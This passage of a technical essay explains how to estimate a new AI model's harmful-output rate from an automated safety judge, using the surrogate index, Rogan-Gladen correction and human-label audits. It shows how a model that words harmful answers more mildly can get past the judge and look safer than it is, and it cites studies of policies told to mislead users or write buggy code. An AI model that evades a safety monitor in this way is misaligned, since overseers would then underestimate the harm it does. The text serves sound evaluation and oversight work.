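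Athey and colleagues use the dataset with outcomes to learn how early results predict the long-term outcome. They then make that prediction for everyone in the other dataset, and compare the average prediction for people who joined with the average for people who did not. They call the prediction the surrogate index. In an evaluation it is the calibration function, learned on one model and applied to another. For the invented judge, 40% of the old model's flagged responses and 0.87% of its passed ones were failures, so the estimate for the new model is

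$$\hat\theta_{new} = 0.40 \times \text{flag rate} + 0.0087 \times (1-\text{flag rate})$$

The method needs three assumptions. Let *W* be 1 if the new model wrote the response and 0 if the old one did, let *X* be the recorded features of the prompt, and let *P* be the dataset the response belongs to. *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are the human labels the old and new models' responses to a prompt would get, and *S*(0) and *S*(1) are the matching judge scores. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

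| Assumption | Formal statement | In an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) given *X*, in the judged data | Both models got the same kinds of prompt |
| Surrogacy | *W* ⊥ *Y* given *S* and *X*, in the judged data | A flagged response is as likely to be a failure whichever model wrote it, and so is a passed one |
| Comparability | *P* ⊥ *Y* given *S* and *X* | A given score means the same in the labelled data as in the judged data |

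The developer can guarantee unconfoundedness by sending both models the same prompts. Unconfoundedness could fail if the developer compared last year's user conversations with this year's, since users may now be asking for different things. Comparability would fail if the judge had been updated since the labelling, or if annotators now had stricter instructions. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers rarely state this assumption, although they rely on it whenever they reuse a relation learned elsewhere. The overlap condition must also hold, which means every combination of score and features in the judged data must be possible in the labelled data.

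Given these assumptions, the proof is short:

$$E[Y\mid W=1] = E\big[\,E[Y\mid S,X,W=1]\;\big|\;W=1\big]$$
$$= E\big[\,E[Y\mid S,X,\text{judged data}]\;\big|\;W=1\big]$$
$$= E\big[\,E[Y\mid S,X,\text{labelled data}]\;\big|\;W=1\big]$$

The first line is always true. The second uses surrogacy to drop the model from the inner average, and the third uses comparability to switch datasets. The developer can estimate everything in the last line.

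Athey and colleagues also prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications in data with this layout. The developer therefore cannot test surrogacy by collecting more judged responses or old labels, and would need human labels on the new model's responses to do so.

### Two relations that might stay the same

Rogan-Gladen, which uses the judge's error rates to correct its flag rate, can also be applied to a new model. It assumes that those error rates stay the same, so the judge still flags 80% of failures and 5% of safe responses. The surrogate index instead assumes that the fraction of failures at each judge score stays the same, so 40% of flagged responses and 0.87% of passed ones are still failures.

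Suppose the new model fails in the same ways as the old one but twice as often, so that its failure rate is 8% and the judge's error rates are unchanged. The judge flags 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.05, or 11%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.11 − 0.05)/0.75, which is exactly 8%. The surrogate index gives 0.11 × 0.40 + 0.89 × 0.0087, or about 5.2%, which is too low because failures are now more common and 58% of the flags are right instead of 40%.

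Now suppose the new model writes twice as many responses of the kind that the judge flags, perhaps because it discusses dangerous subjects more often, with the same mixture of harmful and harmless answers as before. The flag rate rises to 16%, and 40% of flagged responses are still failures. The surrogate index correctly gives 7.1%. Rogan-Gladen gives 14.7% because it uses the old error rates, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this model are both about 90%.

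| What stays the same | Flag rate | True failure rate | Rogan-Gladen | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's error rates | 11% | 8% | 8% | 5.2% |
| The calibration function | 16% | 7.1% | 14.7% | 7.1% |

Plain PPI would carry over the judge's average error of 4 percentage points, so its estimates of 7% in the first case and 12% in the second would both be wrong.

For a yes-or-no judge, both formulas are straight lines through the old model's results, a flag rate of 8% and a failure rate of 4%, but their slopes differ. Each extra percentage point in the flag rate adds 1/J, or 1.33 points, to the Rogan-Gladen estimate, but only 0.39 points to the surrogate index. The ratio of the smaller slope to the larger is 0.29, which equals the judge's squared correlation with the human label. So if the judge's error rates are stable, the surrogate index reflects only 29% of any change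 in the failure rate. With a better judge, the slopes are closer and choosing the wrong formula causes a smaller error.

The lines meet only at the old flag rate. If the flag rate has changed by more than chance would explain, at least one of the two relations must have changed too, unless the judge is perfect. Both formulas can also be wrong when the flag rate is unchanged. For example, if the new model failed 10% of the time, and the judge had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 96.7% on it, the flag rate would still be 8% and both formulas would give 4%.

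The developer therefore has to decide, from what they know about how the models differ, which relation is more likely to still hold for the new model, though quite possibly neither does. Stable error rates are plausible if the new model's failures and safe responses look like the old model's and only their proportions have changed. This is the usual assumption in medicine when a disease becomes more common but its presentation in patients stays the same. A stable calibration function is more plausible if the new model's responses with a given score are much like the old model's responses with that score, and only the distribution of scores has changed.

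### When the worse model looks better

Suppose the successor phrases its harmful answers more mildly, so the judge catches fewer of them and its sensitivity falls to 50%. The successor also refuses without explaining why the request was dangerous, so the judge raises fewer false alarms and its specificity rises to 98%. The true failure rate rises from 4% to 6%.

The judge flags 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 4.9% of the new model's responses, down from 8% for the old model. Rogan-Gladen estimates a failure rate of about zero (−0.2%), and the surrogate index estimates 2.8%. Both estimates make the new model look safer, although it fails 1.5 times as often as the old one.

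The confidence interval does not reveal the surrogate index's error. With 500 old labels and 20,000 judged responses, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7% to 3.9%, which excludes both the true rate and the old model's 4%. With 5,000 old labels, the interval would narrow to between 2.4% and 3.1%.

The surrogate index is 3.2 points too low, and 2.2 of those points come from passed responses. Their failure rate has risen only from 0.87% to 3.2%, but they make up 95% of all responses. The other point comes from flagged responses, 61% of which are now failures.

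Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy that is positively correlated with the outcome but makes the outcome worse. Here, the new model gets fewer flags, and flagged responses from either model are far more likely to be failures than passed ones, yet failures have increased.

Prentice proposed the surrogacy condition in 1989 as a way to decide whether a proxy could replace the real outcome in a clinical trial. The heart drugs that suppressed irregular rhythms and increased deaths became the standard example of what can go wrong without it. Chen, Geng and Jia gave the paradox a formal definition in 2007. They also showed that it can happen even if a drug affects survival only through heart rhythm. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce their invented numbers, which describe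 two kinds of patient whom the doctors cannot tell apart:

| | 70% of patients | 30% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rhythm without the drug | 2% | 98% |
| Steady rhythm with the drug | 99% | 79% |
| Survival if the rhythm is irregular | 98% | 0% |
| Survival if the rhythm is steady | 99% | 98% |

The drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%, even though it raises the overall share of patients with a steady rhythm by 62 percentage points, and giving everyone a steady rhythm instead of an irregular one would raise survival by 30 points. This happens because the drug steadies the hearts of the larger group, nearly all of whom would have survived anyway, but disturbs the rhythm of some patients in the smaller group, whose survival depends on a steady rhythm.

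### What would rule the paradox out

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of possible eye-based measures, lists three questions that VanderWeele suggested in a 2013 discussion of the paradox for judging whether a proxy might mislead. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy? Could the proxy and the outcome be associated only because something else affects both? Could the people whose proxy the treatment changes be different from those whose outcome depends on the proxy?

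The last of these happens in the heart example, and it can easily happen with prompts. In an earlier version of the invented example, a fifth of the prompts contained a known attack. The old model failed on 16% of attack prompts and 1% of ordinary ones, and the judge flagged 17% of its responses to attack prompts and 5.75% of its responses to ordinary ones. Suppose that for the new model, the flag rate rises to 22% on attack prompts and falls to 3.5% on ordinary ones, while the calibration function for each kind of prompt stays the same. The overall flag rate falls from 8% to 7.2%, and a surrogate index that ignores the kind of prompt falls from 4% to 3.7%. But the true failure rate rises from 4% to 4.5%, because flags on attack prompts are usually right and flags on ordinary prompts are usually wrong. A developer who recorded the kind of prompt and used a separate calibration function for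 each kind would get the correct estimate of 4.5%.

Robbins and colleagues analyse the effect of a hidden common cause, assuming linear relationships. Suppose an unrecorded factor, such as how dangerous the prompt is, raises both the judge's score and the chance of failure. If a new model shifts the score by β, the surrogate index estimates the change in failures as β(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the proxy's own effect on the outcome and *b* is the extra association due to the hidden factor. The true change is β*a*. In medicine *a* may be large, since a steadier heartbeat can save a life. But a judge's score has no effect on the response it describes, so *a* is zero. If the new model's milder wording lowers the scores and changes nothing else, the estimated improvement is entirely false.

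Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for a hidden common cause by recording two further measurements related to it. They still have to assume that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy, because no record contains both the treatment and the outcome.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, which it credits to Parast and colleagues (2024), that together exclude the paradox. For a yes-or-no judge they amount to the following:

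| Condition | In the example where failures rise to 6% |
|---|---|
| Passed responses are safer than flagged ones | Holds for both models |
| The new model gets no more flags than the old one | Holds: 4.9% against 8% |
| Among responses with the same verdict, the new model's are at least as safe as the old model's | Fails for flagged and for passed responses |

They work because fewer flags would lower the old model's failure rate if nothing else changed, since passed responses are safer than flagged ones. Replacing the old responses with new ones that are at least as safe at each verdict cannot then raise the rate. The last condition is a one-sided version of surrogacy. It allows the new model's responses to be safer than the old model's at a given verdict, but not less safe. A developer who only wants to know whether the new model is worse can rely on this weaker assumption, but checking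 it still requires labels from the new model.

Yin and colleagues found a condition that rules out the paradox and that medical researchers can check without any outcomes from the new treatment. The proxy's own effect on the outcome must be larger than a threshold, which they calculate from the old treatment's results and the new treatment's proxy values. In the heart example, where the paradox does occur, the effect is 0.30 and the threshold is about 0.37, so the condition is not met. The condition doesn't help with a judge, because a judge's scores have no effect on the outcome.

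### Using more than one verdict

In an example from Athey and colleagues, a company learns from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy, and then uses clicks to evaluate a new advertisement. If the new one is clickbait, clicks go up but sales do not. Time spent on the seller's website would probably differ between the two kinds of advertisement, so using both measurements should reduce the bias. They make the same argument about education, where a programme may affect earnings through mathematics, language and social skills, and a test of only one of these would miss its effects through the others.

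A developer could ask the judge several questions about each response, such as whether it refuses, whether it gives specific instructions, and whether those instructions would work. If the new model has merely become more polite, its responses may get a better overall score while the judge's answers about specific instructions stay the same.

The evaluator has one advantage over the medical researcher. A drug can affect the heart in ways that a rhythm monitor doesn't record, but annotators who don't know which model wrote a response can react only to the prompt and the text. Once both are fixed, the label cannot depend on the model. Surrogacy fails because the judge reduces the text to one verdict, so recording more about each response brings the developer closer to the case where surrogacy holds.

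The method needs overlap, meaning that the old model's labelled responses must share the features of the new model's responses. The more features the developer records, the fewer labelled responses there are for each combination. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so 500 labelled responses leave more than half of them without a label. If the new model writes in a style the old one never used, the developer has no labels for that style, and the estimate depends on the curve fitted to responses in other styles.

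A developer can also ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example where failures rise to 6%, the surrogate index would rise from 2.8% to 5.3% if the new model's passed responses failed four times as often as the old model's. Moderate doubt about the passed responses is therefore enough to remove the apparent improvement. Athey and colleagues derive formal limits of this kind. Once surrogacy is in doubt, the data give a finite range for yes-or-no outcomes but rule out nothing if the outcome can take any value. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) replaces surrogacy with an assumed link between treatment and outcome among cases with the same proxy value. A researcher can then vary the link and see how the estimate changes.

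### How surrogates have performed

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a California job-training experiment that had followed participants for nine years. They hid the long-term outcomes at one site, Riverside, and hid who had received training at three others. Training at Riverside actually raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The surrogate index estimate was 1.1 points using one quarter of early data and 6.1 using six quarters. Averaging the effect over those six quarters would have given 11.7 points, which is too high because the programme's benefits later faded. When Athey and colleagues restored the hidden data and tested surrogacy directly, it clearly failed with three quarters of data or fewer.

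In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index also matched the real effect on 18-month revenue once it had more than a month of data.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the method on 200 experiments at Netflix, covering 1,098 changes to its personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each change's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a method that never predicted a significant effect would have agreed about 79% of the time.

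The results for changes worth launching are more informative. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the surrogate index, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none were significantly harmful. They included 65% of all the changes with a significant benefit at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Netflix would probably gain more from running many short experiments than it would lose by missing some good changes. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release faces a different trade-off, since one missed harm may matter more than many missed improvements.

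The Netflix proxy was also unusually close to the outcome. It was the same measurement over a shorter time, and the first 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day average it was used to predict, whereas a judge score is not part of the human label.

At a workshop reported in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), most of the 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive ways of making money from games, and changes to how platforms rank content by quality. When Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy, watch time was down by 0.5%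 after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

These exceptions are more relevant to safety evaluation than the general rule, because in each the proxy gave a high score to something that looked good at first but was bad on reflection. The workshop also discussed how a proxy can stop being predictive when teams optimize for it. Engagement after seven days may predict engagement after 60, but not once a team starts sending users a notification every seventh day. A developer who trains a model against its judge runs the same risk.

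The experts generally agreed that a surrogate works only for experiments similar to the ones it came from. A surrogate learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking, and even within one kind of experiment it can go out of date. They also warned that surrogates often produce much narrower confidence intervals than the long-term measurement would, and that these intervals don't account for errors in the assumptions. Reversals may be more common than the workshop thought. As Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge, little systematic evidence is public, and platforms tend to stop experiments that are going badly before anyone can see their long-term effects.

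They mainly recommend running at least a few long experiments, because nobody can validate a surrogate without them. A developer can use its own past releases in the same way. If people labelled responses from each of the last six models, the developer can check how well changes in the flag rate predicted changes in the failure rate. The two changes should be measured on separate responses. A sample that happens to contain extra failures will also contain extra flags, so measuring both on the same 500 responses makes them move together by chance. Sigerson and colleagues recommend splitting each experiment's data to avoid this. A developer can do so by measuring the flag rate on the unlabelled responses.

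### Adding a few labels from the new model

Accuracy on old data is a poor guide to whether a proxy will work after a change. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated disease that depends equally on two hidden factors, only one of which the treatment changes. Dean and colleagues trained one AI model on data that measured the treated factor well and the other badly, and a second on data with the reverse problem. The two models were equally accurate on untreated patients, each explaining about 51% of the variation in outcomes. But the treatment effect estimated from the first model's predictions was off by 0.01, while the estimate from the second's was off by 0.53, roughly four-fifths of the effect.

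They then supplied true outcomes for 250 of the 5,000 treated patients (5%) and used a form of PPI to correct the predictions. This cut the second model's error from 0.53 to about 0.03. The first model had almost no bias to remove. The correction also gave narrower intervals than using the true outcomes alone, even with the second model, which had missed most of the effect.

Dean and colleagues found a similar pattern in real patients. They used an AI model that predicts heart failure from electrocardiograms to estimate how much two breast cancer treatments harm the heart. The uncorrected estimates were better for anthracyclines, which cause structural damage, than for trastuzumab, which interferes with signalling. When they corrected the estimates using true outcomes for half the patients, the results for both treatments were consistent with a conventional analysis. They recommend correcting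 the estimates in general, since surrogacy can't be tested without outcomes from treated patients.

A developer who has started labelling the new model's outputs must still decide how much to rely on the old model's labels. Assuming surrogacy makes an estimate look more precise even if the assumption is false. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an HIV trial of 2,139 participants. The outcome was the CD4 immune cell count after 96 weeks, which was missing for 37% of participants, and the proxy was the same count after 20 weeks. Using the proxy only to fill in missing outcomes gave a standard error of 9.2 cells. Assuming surrogacy reduced the standard error to 3.9 cells, but it also roughly halved the estimated benefit of treatment, to 31 cells.

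The method starts from a safe estimate, which doesn't need surrogacy, and switches to one that does only if the expected gain is worth it. For each candidate, it takes the squared difference from the safe estimate, subtracts the part that sampling noise would explain, and adds the candidate's own variance. It then uses the estimate with the smallest total. In large samples, this does no worse than always using the safe estimate, provided surrogacy either holds or is clearly violated. In simulations with 1,000 participants, moderate violations sometimes went undetected, and the 95% intervals then contained the true value less than 95% of the time. This problem disappeared with 20,000 participants.

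A similar calculation for the invented models shows how many labels this kind of safeguard needs. Suppose people label 100 random responses from the new model and find the expected six failures. The variance of that 6% estimate is 5.6 squared percentage points. The surrogate index is about 3.2 points lower, which is 10.4 when squared. Subtracting the 6.0 that sampling noise would explain leaves 4.4, and adding the index's own variance of 0.3 gives 4.7. This is less than 5.6, so under the rule the developer uses the surrogate index and reports a failure rate of 2.8%. With 200 labels and 12 failures, the totals are 2.8 for the human labels and 7.6 for the surrogate index, so the developer correctly reports 6%.

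## Checking whether the judge's errors have changed

The surrogate index put the invented successor's failure rate at 2.8% when the true rate was 6%, and only human labels on the new model's responses could have revealed the error. Some developers run a cheap check in which the judge periodically re-scores a fixed set of labelled responses. If its agreement with the human labels drops, the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated it. But the set never changes, so the result cannot depend on anything the new model writes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, points out that this check can confirm that a judge is stable, but not that it is accurate on new outputs.

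Li also measured how much a fixed judge's accuracy varies between models. The study used 35 coding agents that had all tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Automated tests had established which fixes worked, and three judges assessed the fixes without seeing the test results. On the same bugs, the judges accepted failed fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. They also recognised the more capable agents' working fixes more often, but the difference was smaller, so Youden's J fell as agent capability rose. This is a correlation across public systems, and Li does not claim that capability causes it. Still, a new model is usually more capable than the one it replaces, so a developer should expect the judge to be less accurate on the new model.

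### Testing the average gap

Landesberg and Narayan propose an audit. The developer labels a few of the new model's responses, picked at random, and tests whether the old correction is right on average for them. Let *f*(*S*) be the calibration function learned from the old model. For the new model,

$$E[Y] - E[f(S)] = E[Y - f(S)]$$

The left side is the error in the surrogate index. The right side is the average gap between the human label and the calibrated score, which the developer can estimate from the new labels. A one-sample t-test divides this estimated gap by its standard error to test whether the gap is further from zero than chance would explain.

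This condition is weaker than surrogacy because errors at different scores can cancel out. A correction can pass the audit overall and still be wrong for one kind of prompt. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the gap within ten bins of the judge score when this matters.

A failed audit doesn't show that the judge's error rates have changed, either. In the earlier case where the new model failed twice as often but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the surrogate index estimated a failure rate of 5.2% instead of 8%, so it would fail an audit with enough labels. Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem in data where one of two answers wins. When they changed the share of wins in the labelled data from about half to 30% or 70%, their calibrated estimates were off by 14 percentage points, while Rogan-Gladen estimates stayed within 0.7 points. A developer who uses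 Rogan-Gladen should therefore audit that estimate by comparing it with the failure rate in the new labels.

Their main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five "policies", meaning a model together with its instructions. The policies were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model rerun with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model told to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, rather than people, supplied the expensive "oracle" labels using the same grading prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one. If people disagreed with both models in the same way, the audit would not detect it.

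The uncorrected judge put 90.9% of pairs of policies in the right order. The recommended correction, which also takes the length of the response into account, averaged 94.4% across all sample sizes and labelling rates. It reached 99% with all the prompts and 5% of them labelled. The correction made much more difference to the confidence intervals:

| 95% interval | How often it contained the true value |
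|---|---|
| Around the raw judge score | 0% |
| Around the calibrated score, treating the calibration function as exact | 15% to 52% |
| Corrected for the average gap, refitting the calibration function on each resample | About 95% |

These figures exclude the misleading policy, where the authors expected the correction to fail. The audit flagged that policy, with an average gap of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the calibrated scores had overstated its quality. The other three new policies passed. In a separate test on programming problems, where unit tests provided the ground truth, the audit also flagged a model told to write buggy code (a gap of −0.28) and GPT-4o-mini judging its own code.

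A gap of 0.31 is easy to detect. About 20 labels would be enough even if individual gaps had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a high estimate for this scale. A safety evaluation may need to detect a gap ten times smaller.

### Comparing error rates between models

Fiedler suggests a different check. The evaluator estimates J separately for each model and looks at whether it is reasonably high for both and whether the difference is close to zero. Both matter because of what happens when Rogan-Gladen uses the old model's error rates on a new one:

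$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,(\text{sens}_{new}-\text{sens}_{old})+(1-\theta)(\text{spec}_{old}-\text{spec}_{new})}{J_{old}}$$

Fiedler derives this for pairs of models, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) proves the same result for agents whose transcripts differ in ways that affect the judge. For the invented successor, the judge's sensitivity fell from 80% to 50% and its specificity rose from 95% to 98%. The bias is (0.06 × −0.30 + 0.94 × −0.03)/0.75, or −6.2 points, which turns a true rate of 6% into an estimate of −0.2%. The small rise in specificity accounts for about three-fifths of the bias.

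The numerator is the change in the flag rate caused by the judge's new errors, and dividing by J makes it larger. A change of 3 points becomes 4 points if J is 0.75 and 10 points if J is 0.3. Fiedler shows that no other formula can avoid this if it uses one model's labels for another. A one-point change in the true rate changes the flag rate by only J points, so any estimate has to divide by J to recover the true change, which also magnifies every error in the flag rate. If PPI++ has to use another model's labels, the only weight that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns the formula into Rogan-Gladen.

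Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. The judge's J was 0.3 on one model and ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on the other. When J differed by 0.3 between the models, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected judge, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model performed much better.

The effect was just as strong on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the truth. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were as follows (differences are Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets):

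| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in accuracy | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| J on Gemma and on Qwen | 0.09 and 0.38 | 0.40 and 0.52 |
| Difference in J | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Raw judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| PPI++ with labels from each model | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

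In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge often rejected its correct reasoning. The raw scores therefore favoured Qwen, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 made this false lead almost three times as large. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave −21.8 points with the shared correction. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the difference. PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when the judge is this weak, so the exaggeration may be partly due to which questions happened to be in the labelled third.

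In biology, the difference in J clearly indicated that the judge's errors had changed. In mathematics, its interval included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction still produced a seemingly clear difference between two models that were practically equal.

J has a further weakness when failures are rare, because sensitivity and specificity can change in opposite directions and leave J the same. Suppose the invented judge's sensitivity fell from 80% to 77% on a new model while its specificity rose from 95% to 98%, so that J stayed at 0.75. If the new model failed 4% of the time, the judge would flag 5% of its responses, and Rogan-Gladen with the old sensitivity and specificity would estimate a failure rate of zero. An evaluator should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately for changes.

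Li found that reusing old error rates made comparisons between successive versions of coding agents less accurate. Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the uncorrected estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's results with the older version's error rates increased this error to 19.5 points. For web agents, whose results experts had checked, the same kind of correction increased the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. Noise in the estimated error rates cannot explain the web-agent result, because the correction never increased the error as much when Li simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent.

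### Human audits of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether safety judges remain accurate when the model, the attack and the kind of harm change. The study took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and collected outputs from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. People graded the outputs from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The study compared these labels with the verdicts of four published safety judges.

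Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy also depended on the combination of model and attack. When attackers simply asked for the harmful content, one judge was right on 45% of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Changing the judges' thresholds would not have helped much. For example, JailJudge scored a harmful Llama output higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

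These figures describe unusually hard cases. The researchers asked people to label only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless output in the study. The invented judge agrees with people on 94.4% of all responses, but if an evaluator tested it only on responses it had flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless, it would score exactly 50%. A different judge that tends to make the same mistakes would also score close to 50%. This is a form of verification bias, so "coin flip" is not a measure of these judges' accuracy in ordinary use.

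The paper also gives two totals for its labelled outputs, 6,642 and 6,442. The two batches of labels, 2,370 and 4,272, add up to the larger one. The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so it appears to have swapped the percentages. If the counts are right, people agreed with only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the share of the judge's flags that people confirmed. Several attacks then look much less effective. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate has the lowest corrected rate. The correction removes false alarms but leaves out the failures the judge missed, so it would give 3.2% instead of 4% for the invented judge.

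*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had people check outputs that its automatic evaluators had passed as well as ones they had flagged. Over 600 examples, the evaluators agreed with people 89.0% of the time but missed 23.6% of the harmful outputs (33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity). Part of the sample contained equal numbers of flagged and passed outputs, so unless the researchers reweighted it, the true share of harmful outputs missed is probably higher. Because the miss rate varies this much by subject, the evaluators' overall sensitivity would differ between two models just because one failed more often in biology and the other in cybersecurity.

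### How many labels an audit needs

The number of labels depends on the size of the gap, Δ, and on how much individual gaps vary, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the usual 5% test, a developer needs

$$m = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For the invented successor, the old calibration function gives flagged responses a value of 0.40 and passed ones 0.0087. A new response then produces one of four gaps:

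| Response | Share of responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, failure | 3.0% | +0.60 |
| Flagged, safe | 1.9% | −0.40 |
| Passed, failure | 3.0% | +0.99 |
| Passed, safe | 92.1% | −0.01 |

The average gap is 3.2 percentage points and the standard deviation is 20.6 points, so the audit needs about 320 labels. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 for each new model, which is often too few for a gap of this size:

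| Labels from the new model | Failures expected among them | Chance of detecting the gap | 95% margin of error for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 20% | ±5.7 |
| 100 | 6 | 35% | ±4.0 |
| 200 | 12 | 60% | ±2.9 |
| 320 | 19 | 80% | ±2.3 |
| 500 | 30 | 94% | ±1.8 |

Once the developer has 320 new labels, they hardly need the old ones. The new labels alone would give a failure rate of 6%, with an interval of about 3.4% to 8.6%. Adding the average gap to the surrogate index also gives 6%, with a slightly narrower interval of 3.7% to 8.3%. This sum is the same kind of estimate that the calibration-function method gives for labels from a single model, so the audit measures the gap exactly as precisely as the same labels measure the corrected failure rate. The audit saves labels only when the developer is looking for large errors, like the 31-point error for the misleading policy.

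Giving flagged responses a larger share of the labels helps a little, because they vary more. Raising their share from one label in twenty to about one in eight would reduce the number of labels needed from 320 to about 270.

The 320 labels are enough to test whether this index is wrong for the new model, but not whether the relation between score and label has changed. The index could also be wrong because the original 500 labels were an unlucky sample, and allowing for that raises the number needed to about 420. Detecting the fall in J from 0.75 to 0.48 would take about 3,500 new labels, because the original sample contains only about 20 failures and so gives a poor estimate of the old sensitivity. When failures are rare, the average gap is much more practical to test.

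### Finding no gap and showing that it is small

With 100 labels, the invented successor would pass the audit about two-thirds of the time, even though it fails more than twice as often as the index indicates. Passing means only that the labels did not reveal a gap. To show that any gap is small, the developer has to decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

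Suppose the developer can accept an index that understates the failure rate by up to one percentage point. Even if the new model behaved exactly like the old one and the index had no error, the developer would need about 1,700 new labels to have an 80% chance of showing that the understatement is within this limit. Those labels would be enough to estimate the failure rate directly, with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the developer wouldn't need the old ones.

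Li gives a similar comparison for the coding agents. With 250 tasks, a difference in judge error typically had to shift a comparison by at least 8.4 points before a test would usually detect it. Half of the true differences between versions were smaller than 5 points, so a judge could pass the test and still have errors larger than the improvement the developer was trying to measure.

Comparing the judge's accuracy on the old and new data doesn't reliably show whether the old calibration still works. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied 1,176 cases in which they calibrated a judge on one subject and used it on another. The difference in the judge's accuracy between the two subjects had a correlation of only 0.25 with how badly the calibration carried over, and the interval included zero. For responses from a second model, the correlation was 0.09. They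 instead use a separate set of audit labels to calculate a minimum for the calibration error. A high minimum is a reason to reject the old calibration, but a low one doesn't show that the calibration is safe to use.

Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for a developer labelling in batches and stopping as soon as the result looks clear. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating the interval after every item up to 3,000. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

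### When the audit fails

A developer whose audit fails already has some randomly sampled labels for the new model and can use them to estimate that model's failure rate, with either PPI++ or a new calibration function. Landesberg and Narayan mention the simpler option of adding the average gap to the old estimate, but they prefer to refit the calibration function because adding the gap corrects only the average. That correction is enough if the developer needs only the overall failure rate.

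However, the developer should use the new labels to correct every estimate, whether or not the audit fails. With 100 labels, the test detects a measured gap only if it is about 4 points or more. A developer who made the correction only after a failed audit would report 2.8% about two times in three and usually something near 7% or higher the rest of the time, but almost never the true 6%.

The developer can also recalibrate within strata, fitting a separate calibration function for each kind of prompt or response. The old labels are enough if each stratum's function still holds, as in the earlier example with attack prompts. But if responses within each stratum have changed, as when a new model words its harmful answers more mildly, the developer needs new labels in every stratum.

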